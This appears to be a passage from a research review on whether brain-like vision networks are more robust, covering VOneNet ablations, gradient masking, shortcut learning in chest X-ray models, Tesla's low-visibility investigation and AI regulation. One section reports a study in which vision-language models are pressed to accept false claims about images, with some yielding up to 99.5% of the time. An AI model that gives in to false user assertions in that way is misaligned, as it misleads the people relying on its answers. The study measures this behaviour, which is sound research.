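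Removing parts of the VOneNet one at a time showed that much of its robustness depended on noise. Without the noise, accuracy under attack dropped by 30.6 points to about 20%, only four points better than the ordinary network, while accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose slightly. Noise isn't the whole explanation, because adding it to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the VOneNet's overall improvement. Training with noise also led the later layers to learn features that were harder to disturb, since more than half of the gain remained when the researchers switched the noise off for the attack.

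The VOneNets with and without noise predicted V1 about equally well. This makes sense because neural predictivity is calculated from averaged responses, which don't show how much a neuron's responses vary. A network can therefore lose most of its robustness to attacks without its V1 score changing much.

The exact mix of filters mattered less. Choosing their properties evenly, instead of copying the macaque distributions, made no clear difference to scores under attack and lowered scores on corruptions by 1.1 points. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) repeated this comparison on a smaller image set and found a larger effect, a relative drop of 8.72% in robustness to corruptions. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extended the approach by also simulating the processing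 before V1.

Some changes improved one kind of robustness but reduced another. Removing the filters for fine detail, for example, lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.9. The 2024 survey describes a later system that combines several V1 simulations, each suited to a particular attack or corruption. This is sensible engineering, but the front end is then tuned for robustness and not only for similarity to V1.

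### Gradient masking

A weak attack can make a model seem more robust than it is. Most white-box attacks use the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

Suppose a network rounds each brightness value to 0 or 1 before classifying the picture. Raising a value from 0.49 to 0.51 could flip the answer. But the gradient at 0.49 is zero, because a small enough change doesn't affect the rounded value. A gradient attack would stop where it started, and the network would look robust. Random noise can have a similar effect by making the gradient point in a different direction each time.

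To guard against this, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradient samples at every step of the attack. They also checked that accuracy fell steadily to zero as they allowed larger changes to the image, and that attacks with more steps reduced accuracy more. Both results suggest that the gradients were useful to the attacker.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared Brain-Score models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* but had to leave out all seven VOneNets because AutoAttack would not run on them. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Hoak and colleagues attribute the failure to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier work may have overestimated how robust VOneNets are.

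That is possible, but an attack's failure to run doesn't show that a working attack would succeed, and they have no accuracy figures for the VOneNets. The checks from 2020 and the robustness that remained with the noise off make it unlikely that masking accounts for the whole gain. A more direct test would use only attacks that need no gradients and average the network's outputs over many noisy passes.

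### Correlations across models

Hoak and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether brain-like models are harder to fool. Of the 434 models with Brain-Score results, 197 were in the public registry. Removing the VOneNets and 72 models that would not load or could not do the ImageNet task left 118. The researchers attacked each one with image perturbations of three sizes, 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. These are smaller than the 4/255 common in robustness benchmarks, because the researchers wanted attacks weak enough to separate the models instead of defeating nearly all of them.

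The study compared each model's accuracy under attack with its scores on 106 benchmarks, averaged within three groups. The engineering benchmarks measure accuracy on distorted or unusual images.

| Average score | Variance in robustness explained, at most | Attack sizes with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | all three |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | smallest |
| Engineering | 27% | two smallest |

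Explaining 13% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, far below the 0.85 from 2020. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one covers only V1 and a smaller, more uniform group of networks, while the later one averages over several brain areas. Leaving out the VOneNets, which predict V1 very well, may also have lowered the later correlation. Even so, testing a model on distorted images would reveal more about its robustness than its average neural score would.

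A few individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. They included V1 and V2 responses to textures, and tests of whether a network names the shape or the texture in a cue-conflict image. Hoak and colleagues group these together as measures of texture preference, but a network could predict how V1 neurons respond to textures and still name objects by their shape. But many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under the two stronger attacks.

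With 106 benchmarks and 118 models, chance alone would produce about five correlations stronger than 0.18, positive or negative, at each attack size. The strongest observed correlations are probably real, but the researchers picked them out after seeing the results, so they should be checked on new models. The V1 result also seems to use the same recordings as Dapello and colleagues' 2020 study, so it supports their finding but doesn't extend it to new neurons.

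Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, tested a different kind of robustness in 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They showed each model a photograph with a false claim about it, such as that a visible dog wasn't there. If the model disagreed, they pressed harder in a second message. Each model received 6,400 such prompts, and the share of false claims eventually accepted ranged from 3.7% to 99.5% across the models.

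Shah and colleagues also used ridge regression to measure how well each model's image-processing part predicted functional MRI responses in eight people. Models that better predicted the early visual areas, mainly V1 to V3, tended to accept fewer false claims, with a correlation of −0.441. They call this relationship reliable. The bootstrap interval, from −0.740 to −0.031, just excludes zero, and the correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out.

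Twelve models are too few to support that conclusion. The paper's permutation test gives a p-value of 0.071, and it counts only negative correlations as evidence. A standard 95% interval for this correlation and sample size runs from about −0.81 to 0.18. The check that leaves out one model at a time adds little, because any two of the resulting sets share ten of their eleven models. The correlation for visual cortex as a whole was not significant. For early visual areas and false claims that an object was absent, the p-value was 0.040, but this was the only one of 30 comparisons below 0.05, and it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

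The individual models don't fit the pattern well either. Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest score for early visual areas, 0.362, but accepted 73.1% of the false claims. Two SmolVLM models with the same type of image encoder and fairly similar scores, 0.350 and 0.329, accepted 3.7% and 98.6%. Three other models each accepted 80.7% of claims at the first prompt. This could reflect a habit of agreeing, or how the researchers classified answers, more than anything about vision.

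If the true correlation is about −0.44, a study would need roughly 38 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Shah and colleagues propose the better experiment of training a model's image encoder to match early visual cortex and testing whether the model then accepts fewer false claims.

### Whether robustness makes a network brain-like

The correlation could also arise because making a network more robust improves its match with V1. In the 2020 comparison, three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any of the ordinary ones, without being trained on neural data. Including such networks could therefore produce a correlation even if a better match with V1 did not improve robustness. This can't fully explain the correlation, which was still 0.73 without those three networks.

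Evidence on whether adversarial training makes models more similar to IT is mixed. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training and found that a moderate amount gave the best match to IT, by both CKA and linear prediction. But Canatar and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly changed the prediction error in IT. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested nine adversarially trained networks and found them no more similar to macaque V4 and IT than ordinary networks were. Adversarial training had still changed their representations, which had become much less similar to those of the ordinary networks.

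Robust networks don't necessarily categorise images as people do either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 controversial stimuli, each of which two adversarially trained networks classified differently. Sixty people then chose between the networks' two categories.

Each of the four networks agreed with people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made to expose that network, where guessing would give 50%. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Exactly one network in each pair agrees with any given answer, so the four networks' scores had to average 50%. But none of them scored much higher than the others, which a network with human-like categories would have done.

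Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer estimate because they were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks that resisted attacks best did not agree with people any more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only very near natural photographs, and does not directly determine where the network draws the line between categories elsewhere.

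### Small changes that disturb IT neurons

The case for copying the brain assumes that its neurons are hard to disturb. Guo and colleagues tested this by attacking 21 recording sites in macaque IT. For each site $i$, they estimated

$$s_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \left|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the site's response and $\sigma_i$ is how much that response normally varies across images. A value of 1 means that the most damaging small change moves the response by as much as it typically varies from one photograph to another. The limit $\varepsilon$ now applies to the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives about 1.73.

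Nobody can calculate a real neuron's gradient, so the researchers used a fitted model to design the altered photographs, much as Bashivan and colleagues had done for their V4 images. They then retrained the model on the new recordings and repeated the process over six days. For the smallest changes, with $\varepsilon = 1$, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. The neurons are probably more sensitive than these results show, because the model never matched them perfectly.

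IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites, even though the researchers could attack those networks using their exact weights.

People detected the smallest changes 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With changes of about 4 on average, a site responded to pictures from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred. With changes of 10, the firing rate reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category.

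These results weaken the idea that copying IT neurons will make a network exceptionally robust. An ordinary network could still benefit, because its units are much more sensitive than IT neurons. This is consistent with the gains that Dapello, Kar and colleagues report from training on IT. But adversarial training already makes single units at least as robust as copying IT neurons would.

Guo and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why vision seems robust even though individual neurons are sensitive. Monkeys and people may be easier to fool than anyone has shown, because nobody can attack a brain as precisely as a network. Alternatively, the brain may correct errors when it combines the responses of many neurons. If a decision depends equally on 100 neurons, an attack that shifts only one of them changes the average by a hundredth of that shift. The experiment did not try an attack on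 the decision itself, which would aim to push all 100 neurons in the same direction. If the protection comes from how the brain combines neurons' responses, a network could predict every IT neuron well and still lack that protection.

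## Where the assumptions fail in safety-critical use

A hospital buying software to read chest X-rays, or a carmaker buying software to detect vehicles on camera, needs to know which features drive the software's decisions, how it fails on rare inputs, and whether anyone could find and correct a fault. Knowing that a supplier's network predicts neural responses better than rival networks would help only if a high score made dangerous faults less likely or easier to find. Documented faults in medical imaging and driving give some evidence of whether it would.

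### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

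Much of the pneumonia network's apparent skill came from detecting where each X-ray was taken. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the network's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

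This is a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the network is supposed to detect. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates made the network more likely to use it, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but a different split of cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
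|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks that performed best on data from familiar hospitals performed worst on the Indiana data. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the overall pattern is clear.

A brain-match score would probably not have revealed the fault. All five networks started as the same ImageNet-pretrained network, so their scores before training on the X-rays would have been identical. Scoring them again after that training would probably not have helped, because Brain-Score's pictures of objects contain no hospital tokens, and there is no obvious reason why a network that had learned to use the tokens should predict brain responses to those pictures any worse.

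Networks for detecting COVID-19 had an even easier shortcut, which was to recognize where an X-ray came from. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that many developers had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Networks trained this way lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Simpler networks did no better, so excessive size didn't cause the drop.

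### Driving in glare and fog

In March 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA was concerned about how the system performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* reports that the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents to examine. The system includes software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, this software either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. In each of these crashes, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never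 detected it.

These are an investigator's concerns, not a final finding, and it isn't clear from the public accounts which part failed. The cameras may have captured too little information, the network may have missed a vehicle visible in the picture, or the warning software may have failed. Engineers with the recordings could first check whether a person can find the vehicle in them.

A brain-match score would not have distinguished these possibilities, because it measures only the network and the usual benchmarks contain no glare or fog. Even a perfect match on foggy pictures might not show that the network is safe, because people also crash in fog.

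Elon Musk defended Tesla's decision to drop radar and rely on cameras by appealing to the brain. In a post quoted by Jalopnik, he wrote that "humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets". Human drivers show that driving by sight is possible, but not that a particular network with particular cameras can do it in low sun. Radar can also detect a car that neither a camera nor a person can see.

### Whether the task excludes unsafe solutions

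Assumption 1 was that the training task narrows the possible solutions. For a safety case, the task would have to exclude networks that fail in use. The X-ray networks show that it may instead favour such networks, since recognising the hospital was a good way to do well on the training data. Better data would help, but even suitable data can leave more than one solution possible.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These networks can behave very differently on other data, and their held-out performance gives no basis for choosing among them.

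D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers used at the start of the final training stage. Their AUCs varied significantly more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for all the familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new camera. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions also varied more in accuracy on some skin types than on the test set as a whole, although the team treats that result as exploratory.

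The effect also appears on a larger scale with ordinary photographs. Across 50 training runs of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Even if the contravariance principle is correct, it may be little help here, because ten networks could share nearly all of their features and differ in the few that matter for a new camera. A brain-match score could help to choose between them if the networks that matched better also failed less often, but someone would have to show this first. Testing all ten on a few hundred photographs from the new camera is more direct.

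### Whether the score detects the dangerous feature

Assumption 2 was that the score tracks similarity of representation. In a hospital, the score would need to fall when a network picks up a feature it shouldn't use. Forward predictivity may not fall, because the mapping can ignore any feature that the neurons lack. Reverse predictivity might expose units that respond to metal tokens, but only if the test images included them.

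Scores that compare overall geometry could be misleading on medical images. Zech and colleagues found that the features their network extracted varied more with hospital than with pneumonia. Something similar happens in pathology foundation models, large networks trained on microscope images of tissue and then adapted to many tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that images clustered more by medical centre than by tissue or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, in nine of the ten models this work covered, a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. CKA gives most weight to the strongest directions of variation, so two such models could get a high score largely because both separate images by hospital.

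Assumption 3 was that similar representations mean similar computations. In safety-critical use, similarity would have to reveal which features the network uses to reach its answer. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a network doesn't necessarily rely on the hospital an image came from just because the hospital can be decoded from its activity. It describes an experiment in which Zhang removed most of the hospital information from one pathology model's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the diagnostic performance didn't depend on the removed information. A low similarity score wouldn't prove a fault either, since networks with nearly the same outputs can have very different representations.

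### What 3,200 images can rule out

Assumption 4 was that the tested images stand for the untested ones. Suppose that a network and a monkey gave the same answer to all 3,200 pictures in Brain-Score's IT benchmark, which would be a much closer match than any real network achieves. Let $p$ be the true rate at which they disagree. If the pictures are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement at all is $(1-p)^{3200}$. The largest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is given by

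$$(1-p)^{3200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3200} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}070}$$

The perfect result therefore shows only that the disagreement rate is below about 1 in 1,070. At that rate, a hospital taking 200 X-rays a day would have a disagreement roughly every five days, and a car processing a new scene every ten seconds would have one about every three hours. To show that the rate was below one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million pictures with no disagreements.

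Even the weaker bound holds only if the pictures are drawn independently from real use. The 3,200 pictures show only 64 objects. If disagreements depend mostly on the object, the effective sample size is closer to 64 than to 3,200, and the bound would be about 1 in 22. The benchmark contains only briefly shown objects, with no road scenes or medical scans, so it gives no bound on failures in a car or a hospital.

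A random sample of real scenes, by contrast, would contain few of the rare conditions that matter most. If one scene in 10,000 shows a stopped car in thick fog, a random sample of 3,200 scenes has a 73% chance of including none. Engineers therefore need to collect or stage dangerous conditions deliberately.

Averages can also hide rare failures that are present in the test data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured whether biology or a confounder such as staining had more influence on a model's representation of each image. Even when biology dominated for a model's median image, the confounder dominated for some others.

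### Whether the deployed network is the one that matched

Assumption 5 was that what holds for the brain-matched model also holds for the system one wants to explain. For a product, the score would have to come from the exact version in use, with its final weights and usual image processing. Developers normally retrain a published network on scans or road scenes, as Zech and colleagues did. D'Amour and colleagues' ten retinal networks show that even the random numbers used in retraining can affect how a network behaves with a new camera, so a score for the published network doesn't carry over to the retrained one.

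It is also unclear whose brain a medical network should match. For a network that detects pneumonia, a radiologist's visual cortex would be a better target than a macaque's, because the radiologist has experience diagnosing it. But Zech and colleagues point out that the diagnosis also depends on the patient's symptoms and history, which aren't in the image.

### Examining the network itself

Anyone with a network's weights can record every unit without noise, run the network on any number of altered images, remove units and retrain it. Researchers can silence patches of an animal's cortex or retrain the animal, but they can't record every neuron, and their recordings are noisy. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* makes the same comparison to argue that explanations are easier to find in an artificial network than in a brain. This gives neuroscientists a reason to study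 the brain through a network. Engineers can test the network directly, so they have reason to skip comparing it with a brain, which provides only indirect evidence about the network.

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers as well as the lungs. To confirm that the markers affected the output, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-positive X-ray and a negative one without changing the rest of either image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the effect was larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. This is evidence that the markers influenced the predictions causally, which the saliency maps alone could not provide.

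Researchers can also use edited images to correct a fault. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one disease to real X-rays while keeping the rest of the anatomy largely the same. In all four networks tested, the added disease also raised the predicted probability of other diseases. Adding fluid to the lungs, for instance, shouldn't raise the predicted probability of a hernia. Training on a mixture of real and edited X-rays largely removed the problem and improved the AUC for five of six diseases on data from other hospitals.

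The correction also made the retrained network tend to miss a disease when another was present, because each edited X-ray contained only one added disease. When Cooke and colleagues requested fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the edited images. It appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other diseases, so some of the networks' extra predictions of an enlarged heart would be correct. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the generator may leave traces that a network can detect but people can't see.

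A network's internal activity is harder to interpret. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) fitted 17 simple classifiers, or probes, at successive depths of a medical network to find where shortcuts emerge. One task was to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead. Among X-rays without a collapsed lung, the late probes were more confident about those with a drain than about those without. Pedersen and colleagues read this as a sign that a shortcut emerges late in the network. But confidence also rose at the same depth for collapsed lungs without drains, so the late layers probably carry information about the disease too. Some drain labels were also wrong. Of five X-rays that the researchers inspected by eye, three had a visible drain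 but had been automatically labelled as having none.

Testing at another hospital is essential, but it can miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both familiar and new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network can use it and still pass the test. Editing images tests only features that someone already suspects, although image generators can help find candidates by showing what distinguishes one group of images from another.

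A hospital may not have access to the weights of the software it buys, but it can still run edited X-rays through the software and compare the answers. Calculating a brain-match score such as neural predictivity requires the network's internal activity, so the score is no easier for an outsider to check than the software's answers to edited X-rays.

Direct tests also depend on good records. After the fatal crash, Tesla updated the software that detects poor visibility, but Jalopnik reports that a later analysis found the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data and labels led the company to under-report crashes. If the missing crashes differ from the reported ones, engineers could test a fix on every recorded failure and still miss an important fault.

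### The case for using neuroscience in AI safety

The best argument for brain data is that the visual system copes with many situations that make artificial networks fail. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), based on a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists brittle systems among the main gaps in current AI and proposes principles from neuroscience as a remedy.

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) assess several ways to use neuroscience to make AI safer, mainly for future autonomous systems. For vision, they propose building accurate digital twins of sensory areas, working out what makes them robust, and building the same mechanisms into AI. They also consider fine-tuning AI on brain data and interpreting it with methods from neuroscience. They don't assume that human minds are safe in general, and they recommend copying only selected properties, such as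 robust perception.

They estimated how much data the twins would need by fitting curves to results from ten studies. To predict 80% of the explainable variance for natural images, they project about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. These figures are optimistic because the studies mostly tested the twins on images similar to those used to fit them. Their simulations also show that more data can't make up for the wrong features. If the part of the model shared by all neurons can capture only 60% of what drives a neuron, predictions will never exceed 60%, however long the recording.

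This programme uses the brain as a source of designs and training signals, and engineers could still test the resulting network directly. It therefore doesn't rely on the inference that fails in the X-ray and driving examples. The gains from training on neural recordings and from simulating V1 give some reason to pursue it, but it is not yet known whether it can produce a safer medical or driving system.

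*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* also argues that a mechanism found in one network should appear in others, because otherwise it may be a quirk of that network. This is a good rule for science, which aims for general knowledge, but a safety engineer has to care about quirks as well. If a clinic uses the only one of ten retinal networks that misreads images from a new camera, the fault matters even though the other nine don't have it.

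Comparisons with people, which require no neural recordings, can also help flag suspicious features. The human maps that Linsley and colleagues used exposed networks' reliance on watermarks and backgrounds, and radiologists could mark scans in the same way. A mismatch warrants investigation but doesn't prove a fault, because networks can use real signs of disease that people overlook. Linsley and colleagues suggest that visual strategies unlike ours may be highly valuable for analysing biomedical images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that some shortcuts are invisible to people, so human maps won't catch them all.

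### What the law and the standards ask for

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) names the EU AI Act among the frameworks that make shortcuts a growing concern for medical AI. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, use data suited to its intended purpose and setting, and keep logs and technical documentation. People must be able to oversee and stop the system. It must also be suitably accurate and robust, including against adversarial examples.

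These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already need approval under EU safety law, which under the original Act included much diagnostic software. The Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle-approval law, whose future rules must take the high-risk requirements into account.

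Carmakers also follow international standards, including ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but aren't adequate for the situation, such as a camera facing low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI, check that the data cover the conditions of use, and assemble evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

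None of these rules requires similarity to a brain. A developer could include a brain-match score as evidence, but would have to show that networks with higher scores have fewer dangerous failures in the relevant conditions. The closest large comparison so far, by Hoak and colleagues, found only a weak relationship between average neural scores and robustness to attacks.
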